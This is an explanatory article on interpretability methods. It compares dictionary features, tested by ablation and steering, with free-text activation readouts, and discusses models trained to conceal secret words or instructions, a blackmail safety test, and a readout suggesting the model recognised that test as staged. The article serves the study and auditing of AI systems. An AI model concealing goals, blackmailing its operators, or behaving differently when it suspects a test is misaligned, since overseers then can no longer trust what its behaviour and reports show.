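# Dictionary features and free-text readouts of model activations: does being able to intervene make a reading more trustworthy?

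## What are dictionary features and free-text readouts, and what does it mean to test one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. To make that prediction, it computes a huge number of intermediate values, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Researchers usually either split these values into components from a learned dictionary and name the components, or give them to a second language model trained to describe in English what they contain.

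A researcher can remove a dictionary component from a running model, or turn it up, and see whether the output changes. A free-text readout usually doesn't come with a component to remove or turn up. Whether this difference is a good reason to trust the dictionary more depends on what the experiment tests.

### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model carries a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector, computes something and adds the result back in, so the vector gathers information from layer to layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this view of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, describes how some layers write features into small subspaces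 of the residual stream and later layers read them.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A forty-layer model processing twenty tokens produces eight hundred activations, each typically thousands of numbers long.

Reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them.

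### Dictionary features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to undo this overlap. It turns an activation $h$ into a list of strengths $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from that list, which Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, write more or less as

$$z = \mathrm{Enc}(h), \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $\hat{h}$ is the rebuilt activation and $b$ is a fixed offset. Each $f$ is one dictionary feature, with a strength $z_f$ that is zero or positive and changes from token to token, and a decoder direction $d_f$, a vector that stays the same after training. If a feature has strength 3 on some token, the autoencoder adds three times that feature's direction to the reconstruction. The autoencoder is called sparse because most strengths are zero on any given token.

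Training pushes down a loss with two parts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give the common form, which in the same notation is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\Omega(z)\right]$$

The squared distance keeps the reconstruction close to the original. The penalty $\Omega$ keeps the list of strengths sparse, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters relative to accuracy. The resulting dictionaries are large. Tan and colleagues worked with 131,072 features for a single layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google.

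Transcoders and crosscoders, two methods related to the sparse autoencoder, also produce dictionary features. A transcoder predicts the output of a model component from its input, so its features describe a step of the computation instead of a state. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several layers, so a single feature can have a direction in each layer. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, along with some dictionaries that span layers.

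The training loss does not measure meaning. As Šekrst and Geld point out, it would be just as low if no human could make sense of any of the directions. Training gives each feature a vector and a rule for when it is active, and the description in words is added later.

A language model usually writes the feature labels, because nobody can label millions of features by hand. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. According to EleutherAI, the research group behind it, the pipeline gives the labelling model snippets of text that activate the feature, with delimiters around the tokens that activate it most, and the model writes an explanation of what the snippets share. A scoring step then checks whether the label predicts where the feature will be active in text the labelling model wasn't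 given.

Labels made this way vary a lot in quality. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a project on generating such labels, first has a model screen existing ones. The model is instructed to be wary of vague labels, such as "important words", and to reject features that mix unrelated meanings.

A good score also doesn't establish that a label is right. Šekrst and Geld, following the OpenAI researchers who first automated the procedure for single neurons, note that the score cannot distinguish a label that captures what a direction does from one that captures something correlated with it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which automatic labels scored well even on random structure. Some of the trouble starts before labelling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, observes that if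 two features of the world always occur together in the training data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The label is therefore a guess, sometimes a well-supported one, about a direction that does exist in the trained dictionary.

### Free-text readouts

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 will blackmail an engineer called Kyle after learning that he is going to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript the model didn't blackmail him, and its written reasoning contained no hint that it took the situation for a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave activations from that transcript to a verbalizer, a language model trained to turn an activation into text. The verbalizer's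 output included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

That sentence is a free-text readout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced it with one half of a natural language autoencoder, whose other half turns the text back into an activation. Most readout methods lack this second half. An activation oracle, for example, takes in activations and answers a researcher's questions about them. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes this method as non-mechanistic, in contrast to the company's main approach, which tries to understand the model's computations by, for example, decomposing activations into meaningful units.

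The attraction is easy to see. Nobody has to inspect a list of numbered features and guess what each is for, and English can express things for which the dictionary may have no entry. The price, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede, is that the verbalizer is a black box. They can't tell which part of an activation led to which words, and the verbalizer might add inferences of its own that the activation doesn't contain. They presume that a sparse autoencoder, a much simpler operation, has less room to make things up. (The language model that writes a feature's label has plenty of room, though, so a dictionary partly postpones this problem.)

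### Present, used, correctly described

Readings of both kinds tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. For example, the sentence about the constructed scenario may mean that the activation carries information that distinguishes staged situations from real ones. It may mean that the model uses this information, so that its decision about Kyle would have been less certain without it. Or it may mean that the information functions inside the model as suspicion of being manipulated, and not, say, as recognition of an artificial style of prompt that has no bearing on anyone's motives.

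Observation can support the claim that information is present. The classic tool is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from activations. If it succeeds on new examples, the activations carry information about the property, or at least about something that goes along with it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but failed on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann, who ran that test, concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that merely correlated with truth in the training sets. Dictionary features have the further weakness that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a dictionary may spread one concept over several features, or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one.

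No observation, however good, can show that a model uses the information in its activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) stated that a probe's ability to extract information is no evidence for or against the model using it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) supported this with experiments comparing models trained on a main dataset with models trained on a control dataset. Probes recovered linguistic properties such as tense about equally well from both, even where a model could not have used the property to do its task.

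To show that a model uses a property, a researcher has to change the activation and see what happens. *Amnesic Probing* is based on the idea that removing a property the model relies on should make it worse at the task. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar case, a model's refusal of harmful requests. An activation might predict refusal very well only because a different concept, encoded in an earlier layer, drives both. Editing the activation would then have no effect on refusal. If an edit does change how often the model refuses, that rules out this explanation. The researcher can then conclude that intervening on the activation changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that the activation is the mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will hold against a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt written to get round the model's training.

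Showing that a description is correct requires an effect that was predicted from the description, not just any effect. Šekrst and Geld take as their model case an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model produced "Austin". When the experimenters suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model replied "Sacramento".

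The choice of replacement makes this a test of the label. If the experimenters had only suppressed the feature and the model had then answered wrongly, they would have learned that the feature mattered, but "Texas", "place names" and "geography question" would all still have been plausible descriptions. We should expect the answer "Sacramento" if the feature stands for the state whose capital the model is about to look up, but it is hard to see why anyone would expect it if the feature stood for "geography question".

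Even so, opinions differ on how much such a result shows. Lamsiyah and colleagues, grading the evidence for a feature's role in a mechanism, count an intervention with the predicted effect as moderate support. They want controls for reconstruction error and alternative pathways before they call it stronger. Joshi and colleagues are stricter, arguing that neither labels nor interventions precisely determine a feature's meaning. They would require counterfactual evidence about what the model would have done on the same input if the activation had been different, and they think counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. A successful prediction is therefore the minimum evidence needed to claim that a description is correct, and it rules out only some rival descriptions.

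### The proposed dividing line, and a doubt about it

The strongest case for dictionaries starts from the equation above. A feature has a strength and a direction, so "remove this feature" specifies a definite operation: subtract $z_f d_f$ from $h$ and continue running the model. Two researchers who disagree about what the feature means will still perform the same subtraction. The result comes from the original model's output, which doesn't depend on anyone's label, so it can contradict the label. Šekrst and Geld make this separation of explanation and test their standard for good interpretability work. They admit that the features in the Dallas experiment belonged to a transcoder standing in for the model, but the real model answered "Sacramento", so the test was still partly independent of the transcoder.

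A free-text readout such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me" has no strength or direction. Researchers have no agreed vector to subtract, and so no agreed experiment that could show the sentence is false. On this view, a claim about a dictionary feature comes with a way to refute it, while even a plausible free-text readout does not.

Intervening on a feature may not support the label that the reader trusts, because the operation acts only on the direction. Subtracting $z_f d_f$ gives the same result whether someone has called the feature "Texas", "the American South" or nothing at all. A label normally summarises the texts on which the encoder gives the feature a high strength, so it describes what activates the feature, whereas an intervention uses the decoder direction and shows what the feature causes. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026)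 makes a related objection to a common way of checking dictionaries, which measures how well a decoder direction lines up with a known one. This geometric match doesn't show whether the feature ever becomes active on a given input, because that depends on the encoder.

A feature that detects a concept well may be poor at steering the model's output towards it. Tan and colleagues had ten AI agents search Gemma's dictionaries for the feature that best represents a given concept. The best agent scored 92.91 out of 100 on how cleanly the chosen feature separated texts about the concept from other texts, close to the 98.92 of features that experts had picked. The best score on how far adding the feature's direction pushed the model's output towards the concept was 31.47, against 57.75 for the experts' choices. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode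 Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects.

A defender of dictionaries can reply that the method is working as it should, since only an intervention could have exposed the gap. This is a good reply when someone has used the label to predict what an intervention will do and then run the intervention. It is less help to a reader who sees a feature labelled "deception" in a list and believes the label because someone could have tested it.

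## How is a dictionary feature tested by changing it?

To test a dictionary feature, a researcher picks a new value for its strength, edits the activation to match, and runs the rest of the model. The researcher then compares the output with what the model produces without the edit. There are several versions of this edit, and they test slightly different things.

### Ablation, clamping and steering

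Suppose a feature has strength $z$ on some token and the researcher wants it to have strength $z'$. The feature was contributing $z\,d_f$ and should now contribute $z'\,d_f$, so the edit adds the difference:

$$h' = h + (z' - z)\,d_f$$

Ablation sets the feature's new strength $z'$ to zero, and clamping sets it to a chosen value. Steering adds a fixed multiple of the feature's direction, $h' = h + \alpha\, d_f$, regardless of the feature's current strength. Tan and colleagues used this form of steering on Gemma.

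Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and a feature has direction $d_f = (0.6, 0.8)$ and strength $z = 5$. The feature contributes $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$, which ablation subtracts. Clamping the strength to 10 adds another $(3, 4)$, because the strength is already 5, and steering with $\alpha = 5$ does the same. On a token where the feature is inactive, clamping to 10 adds $(6, 8)$, steering still adds $(3, 4)$, and ablation changes nothing.

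Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, processes one-sentence film reviews. The features that mattered most on average were often inactive in a given sentence, so ablating them there had no effect. A researcher who wants to know what a feature does on a given input should first check that it is active on that input.

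### The part of the activation that the dictionary misses

A dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly. If $e$ is the error, then $h = \hat{h} + e$. The formula above changes one feature's contribution to $\hat{h}$ and leaves $e$ where it was. Some researchers instead replace the whole activation with the edited reconstruction:

$$h'_{\text{rec}} = \hat{h} + (z' - z)\,d_f$$

This version discards the error. Say the activation in the example is $h = (4, 6)$ and the dictionary rebuilds it as $\hat{h} = (3.5, 6.5)$. Ablation by the first formula gives $(1, 2)$, a change of $(-3, -4)$. The second formula gives $(0.5, 2.5)$, a change of $(-3.5, -3.5)$. Part of that second change is unrelated to the feature and would have happened even if the researcher had passed the activation through the dictionary without editing anything.

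The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can be large. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and reported only that the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. Replacing the activations with such a reconstruction could remove up to 35 per cent of their variance, and that loss alone might well make the model perform worse.

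Anyone who uses the second formula therefore needs an unedited reconstruction as the baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed encode and decode the activation without changing anything, record how much higher GPT-2 scores "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word, and measure each feature's effect from that baseline. This separates the effect of the edit from the effect of substituting the reconstruction, but the experiment still uses a slightly damaged model, and a feature might matter more or less there than in the intact one. The first formula avoids this problem, so it seems the better default.

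### What an effect allows a researcher to conclude

If ablating a feature weakens a behaviour, this suggests that the behaviour depended on the feature for that input. An ablation with no effect is weaker evidence that the feature is irrelevant, because other features may carry the same information or the researcher may have edited the wrong place.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the effect of an edit can depend heavily on where it is made. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller Anthropic model, completed a rhyming couplet whose second line normally ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Turning these features down and a "green" feature up at the line break changed the probability of the final word, but the same edit had no effect at any other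 token tested.

Steering, by contrast, is evidence that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that the model ordinarily produces it that way. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* gives an example from a toy network whose true features are known in advance. In that network, some pairs of features point in opposite directions along the same line. A dictionary feature along this line became active for one member of the pair but stayed at zero for the other, because strengths can't be negative. Ablating the dictionary feature therefore had exactly zero effect on inputs with the second member. Yet steering along the same line with the sign reversed still controlled the second member, and did so very selectively. An auditor who had only the steering result would have wrongly thought that the dictionary feature could be used to monitor the second member.

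Steering also needs a control, since a big enough push in any direction may change what a model writes. Tan and colleagues generated three completions for each prompt: one with no edit, one with the feature's direction added, and one with a random direction of the same length added. A judging model rated how relevant each completion was to the target concept. The feature got credit only for the amount by which its completion's rating exceeded the higher of the other two.

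The best-known steering demonstration uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet. For each feature they examined closely, they wanted to show that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour. To test the first claim, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a proposed description fitted the activating texts, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3. To test the second, they changed the feature's strength. When they set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum in the training data, Claude identified itself as the bridge, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, an online summary of the paper.

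Anthropic put the altered model online for 24 hours in May 2024. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model recommended spending ten dollars on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and that when asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

Nobody could doubt after this that the direction was capable of making Claude talk about the bridge. It was much less clear what the feature did at its usual strengths. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical post, accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high strengths, but points out that on a median text where it is active, the paper's own rating scale calls it irrelevant to the bridge. The post compares the label to naming water "the drowning liquid". (Very high strengths cause other difficulties too, which belong to a later section.)

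### The capital of the state containing Dallas

The strongest published case for testing features by intervention is probably the Dallas experiment. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, first from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data.

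To find out, they needed features that describe steps of a computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to get them. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and usually an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes the information at each position. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder to predict what the MLPs produce. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

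$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} \sum_{f} z_f^{\ell'}\, d_f^{\,\ell' \to \ell}$$

so a feature has a single strength on a given token but a separate direction for each layer it writes to. Putting these predictions in place of the real MLP outputs gives a replacement model. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

The replacement model makes mistakes. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they therefore add the errors back as fixed terms and copy the attention patterns from the original model. On that prompt the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

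$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $z_s$ is the strength of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that stays fixed for the prompt. An attribution graph maps these effects, with features as points and the products as arrows. Since the full graph is too big to read, the researchers cut it down to the most influential parts and group features with related meanings by hand. The "Texas feature" in this experiment, as people usually call it, is one of these groups.

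In the graph for the Dallas prompt, a Dallas group led to a Texas group, and the Texas group and a "capital" group together led to a group that promotes saying "Austin". There were also signs of shortcut reasoning alongside these two steps.

So far this is a hypothesis about the replacement model. Xie and Al-Moubayed's results are a good reason to test it by changing the features. They compared several methods that estimate a feature's influence without editing anything. The main ones agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but poorly with the effects of changing the features.

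Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of any interventions, then inhibited one group at a time in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on Texas. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

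For the swap, they first ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and found a group for California where the Texas group had been. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas group and activated the California one. With one feature for each state and one layer to write to, the edit would be

$$h' = h + (z'_{T} - z_{T})\,d_{T} + (z'_{C} - z_{C})\,d_{C}$$

where $T$ is Texas, with its strength pushed down, and $C$ is California, with its strength pushed up. The real edit did this for every feature in both groups, across several layers. The model answered "Sacramento". Other replacements also worked, though places that aren't US states needed larger injections. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that such features fit less naturally into a computation that was looking for a state.

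Outsiders can now run experiments like this on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) presents a software library of the same name for finding feature circuits and intervening on them. The library has been tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and it lets users set transcoder features to arbitrary values and watch the output change.

### Why "Sacramento" is better evidence than a wrong answer

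If the answer had simply been wrong, it would have fitted both the label "geography question" and the label "Texas". A rough calculation shows how much more evidence the swap can provide.

Suppose someone who accepts the label "Texas" expects "Sacramento" with 80 per cent confidence. Someone who prefers "geography question" should give it only about a 2 per cent chance, even after granting that the answer will be a state capital, because they have no particular reason to pick Sacramento from the 49 capitals other than Austin. The result then favours "Texas" by roughly 40 to 1. These numbers are invented, but a vague description is generally compatible with many outcomes, so no single outcome can support it much.

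The swap can't rule out that the California group may merely make the model more likely to mention Californian things. As long as the prompt still leads the model to name a capital, that would also produce "Sacramento". Separating the two explanations would require a prompt for which they imply different answers.

*ADAG* (2026), a project on describing attribution graphs automatically, reports a less clear result for a similar question. The experimenters steered each group in the graph in turn, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. When they steered the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" had a probability of 52.7 per cent, "Oklahoma" 22.1 per cent and "Atlanta" 11.8 per cent. When they steered the "western state capitals" group, "Austin" had a probability of 96.5 per cent. The first group clearly matters more to this answer than the second, although both labels sound relevant.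 But the result gives little support to the label "Dallas Texas", because Oklahoma and Atlanta would fit "places in the southern United States" about as well.

An intervention is also stronger evidence for an explanation if the explanation predicted the result in advance. Ameisen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. One possible explanation is that the model used the remaining 9 twice, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91, which this explanation doesn't predict. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numerology.

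### Features from the replacement, answers from the original

The Texas and California feature groups came from the transcoder and the answer came from Haiku, so the test's independence depends on how the two networks interact during it.

Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They run the original model on the prompt and use the transcoder to measure the features' strengths. They then change the chosen strengths, calculate how the MLP outputs would change over a range of layers, and hold the original model's MLP outputs at those values. After the last layer in the range, the original model runs normally, except that its attention patterns stay fixed. Simply adding a feature's direction at every layer could count its effect twice, because what the feature writes at layer 2 may already affect what the model does at layer 3.

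Some of the predicted effects therefore can't fail. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites feature B, B excites C, and C makes some word more likely. With attention fixed, the effect of A on B follows almost automatically from the weights, and it is guaranteed if the patching stops at the layer where B reads the residual stream. Only the later effects, on C and on the word, could show that the graph is wrong. So when inhibiting the Dallas group weakens the Texas group, the result may support the graph less than it seems to. The output "Sacramento" was not guaranteed in this way, and Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's actual output as their most important validation.

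Inhibition here is also stronger than ablation. Ameisen and colleagues found that setting features to zero often didn't change the answer meaningfully, so they set them to negative multiples of their original strengths. In the earlier example, a factor of $-1$ turns a strength of 5 into $-5$ and subtracts $(6, 8)$, twice what ablation subtracts. No input could give the feature that strength. They suspect they have to overcompensate because their interventions capture the underlying mechanisms incompletely. That seems plausible, but an inhibition experiment is still partly ablation and partly steering in the opposite direction, which makes it weaker evidence that the model needed the feature.

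Even so, Haiku's own later layers produced "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld argue that the predicted effect would probably not have appeared if the California directions had been an artifact of the transcoder with no role in Haiku's own computation.

Interventions on the original model test only the edits that somebody tries, though, and those edits come from the transcoder's list of features. They can't show that a different list would have matched the model's computation better. Ameisen and colleagues give an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". A graph built from ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, contained a long chain of Copenhagen features, followed by Copenhagen and Denmark features that kept reinforcing each other. The cross-layer transcoder combined the repeated steps into features at the first layer. If the original model also has this mutual reinforcement,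 the simpler graph misses it, and successfully swapping Denmark for another country wouldn't necessarily reveal the omission.

Ameisen and colleagues measured how far the replacement network diverges from the original. With the largest transcoder they trained for a small 18-layer research model, and without corrections for a specific prompt, the two networks had the same most likely next token on 50 per cent of test prompts, after the easy ones were left out. With the corrections in place, they disturbed both networks in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs still had predictive value, since over 20 prompts the influence of one feature on another according to the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with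 the measured effect of ablating the first.

The successful case studies are coarser than these comparisons because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features. They also tried several layers and kept the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published cases, including Dallas, as a biased sample of the ones that worked.

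## Why can most free-text readouts not be tested the same way?

In the Dallas experiment, the label "Texas" belonged to a group of features, and each feature had directions that Lindsey and colleagues could turn down. Suppose they had instead given Haiku's activations to a second language model, and it had produced the text "the model is thinking about Texas". That text could have been just as accurate, but it wouldn't have given them any directions to turn down.

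### How an activation oracle works

In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. In 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues from Anthropic and several other institutions trained models on a broader mix of tasks and called these models activation oracles.

An oracle is usually a copy of the target, the model that researchers want to read, with some extra training. The researchers run the target on a text and save its activations from one layer. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, they add each activation to its residual stream at the matching placeholder, close to the start of the network. If $r$ is the oracle's own vector there and $h$ is the target's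 activation, the new vector is

$$r' = r + \|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

The formula rescales the activation $h$ to the length of $r$, keeping only its direction. If $r = (0, 10)$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the formula adds $(6, 8)$. It would also add $(6, 8)$ if $h$ were $(30, 40)$, so the oracle gets no information about the original activation's length. Adding this vector has the same form as steering, but Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) point out in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* that it changes the oracle and leaves the target unchanged.

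The Anthropic team trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the text just before or after the activations. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true. The remaining 64,000 were about the target's instructions, such as to act like a pirate. All these answers come from the text, its labels or the instructions. Nobody has known answers about what confuses a model, so an oracle asked about confusion has to generalise from easier questions.

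### An answer with nothing to subtract

Suppose the target is working on a logic puzzle that lacks a premise, and the oracle answers "the model is confused about the missing premise". Again there is no agreed vector to subtract, because the answer depends on the whole activation, the question and the oracle's own weights, combined over many layers. A researcher could construct a "confusion direction" separately, perhaps by comparing activations from puzzles with and without the premise. That experiment would test the constructed direction, though, and a colleague who built a different one could get a different result without either of them having misread the oracle. The Anthropic team accept that their method gives up the ability to verify hypotheses through targeted interventions. (Researchers can also work backwards through a reader with gradients to find an edit, which the next section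 covers.)

Even if the oracle does use the activation, it may report its own inference rather than one the target made. Anthropic gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but hasn't combined them. An oracle trained to predict user demographics might infer from those facts that the user is Irish. That answer could be correct about the user but wrong about what the target had inferred.

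### What oracles have found

We might not mind the lack of an intervention if oracles were reliable, and on some tasks they have outperformed methods that give researchers more to work with. The Anthropic team tried them on models that researchers had trained to hide something. In one task, each of twenty models had learned a secret word, such as "moon", and would give hints about it without writing it. The oracle named the word in 21 per cent of cases, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another task, the model was following a concealed instruction. The oracle recovered it 59 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for the best such method, but clever prompting of the model worked better than either.

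On four tasks, the oracles matched or beat every earlier method that used the model's internals, and they were the best method of any kind on three. The earlier methods often needed several steps tuned to each task. For each of the hidden-secret tasks, the oracle needed only one question, the better of two the team had written. It had not been trained on activations from the altered models.

Recovering the text of the conversation can't easily explain these successes, because the secret word wasn't in it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) ran a version of the secret-word task with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. An ordinary oracle still recovered many of the words from targets trained to help the user guess, even when the target was writing text that contained no hints.

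Individual answers are much less dependable. Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on secret words and found them correct on 17 to 65 per cent of samples. Asking an oracle how confident it was didn't help identify the correct answers. In one pair of samples, an oracle reported 100 per cent confidence in both a correct answer and an incorrect one.

### Three other routes to a correct answer

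An oracle can answer correctly without reporting anything about how the target processed its input. It may have recovered the input text from the activations and answered from that, a shortcut called text inversion. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that text inversion could account for good scores on an existing benchmark. They tested readers that predate activation oracles, including one trained by the LatentQA method, with questions such as which currency a country uses.

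The LatentQA reader averaged 64 per cent when given activations from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and so did Llama itself when given the original text and no activations. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from a single layer's activations, and gave this imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy scored 59 per cent to the reader's 45 on which country a food comes from, and 76 to the reader's 84 on which sport an athlete plays. These results don't prove that the reader was working from recovered text, but they do mean that its scores on this benchmark are no evidence that it was doing anything else.

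The answer may also come from what the reader learned in its own training. To separate this from what the target had learned, Li and colleagues trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Readers that hadn't been trained on the biographies got none of the attributes right, although the target had learned them. More worryingly, when the reader had learned the biographies and the target hadn't, the LatentQA reader still gave the attribute from the biography in 12 to 45 per cent of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers may have been correct by chance, but the target had learned nothing about these people for the reader to report.

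Oracles with broader training do better on this test. In the Anthropic team's version, which gave the target only a person's name, accuracy on the open models rose from about 5 per cent without oracle training to about 14 per cent with the full training. On Claude 3.5 Haiku it was 35 per cent. At least some of that information must have come from the target, because the oracle had never seen the biographies.

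A reader's training can also stop it from reporting something. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on activations from a model with a secret word became worse at finding that word, although they had expected it to become especially good at this. For one group of targets, an ordinary oracle named the word 94 per cent of the time, while oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it 35 per cent of the time. A simple probe could still find the word inside these oracles. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore weak evidence that the target's activations lack it.

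Finally, the question can supply much of the answer. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model nearly always recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo then took activations from the passage where the model commits to its answer and gave them to an oracle. The oracle got 2 of 16 right when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and 11 of 16 when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?"

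Naming the options made the oracle more useful, but it then output one of them whatever activations it received. On activations from unrelated prompts, on topics such as recipes and philosophy, it output "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. A reading of "drive" was therefore nearly uninformative, while "walk" carried some information. Just before the model committed to an answer, the oracle output "walk" in 15 of 22 cases. Jo treats these results as preliminary because the samples are small.

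Torrielli and colleagues also got better results by supplying the options. When they had each of four oracles score the twenty possible secret words instead of answering freely, accuracy rose for all four and more than doubled for at least one. But an auditor must already know a good deal to list the candidates, and may not be able to do so for the secrets that matter most.

### Running the oracle without its activations

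The simplest way to check whether an answer comes from the reader's own knowledge is to ask the same question with no activations inserted. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, did this with Qwen3 models, which have learned facts about politically sensitive topics in China but give false answers about them or refuse to discuss them. They asked the oracle whether the target model was hiding information.

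| Topic | Detected censorship, with activations | Detected censorship, without activations |
|---|---|---|
| Falun Gong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Tiananmen Square | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Uyghurs | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The table has only three answers per cell, too few to show that activations made the oracle worse. But someone who saw only the first column might have concluded that the oracle was reading the target's hidden knowledge. The oracle began as a copy of Qwen, so it knew the same facts, and Jakkli and colleagues suspect that its extra training had loosened the censorship.

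Even if the oracle answers differently when given the activations, they may have influenced its answer only by carrying the input text.

### Keeping the words and changing the context

To control for text inversion, researchers can change the text that comes before the words the oracle might recover, while keeping those words the same. The target's activations on those words may then differ.

Jakkli and colleagues built 25 pairs of puzzles, each with a complete version and one missing essential information. For example, the complete version might give the length and width of a swimming pool, and the incomplete version only its floor area. They took 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from the target's written reasoning and asked the oracle whether the target was missing any information. With the complete puzzle, the oracle wrongly answered that something was missing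 59 per cent of the time. With the incomplete puzzle and the target's natural reasoning, it gave that answer 78 per cent of the time.

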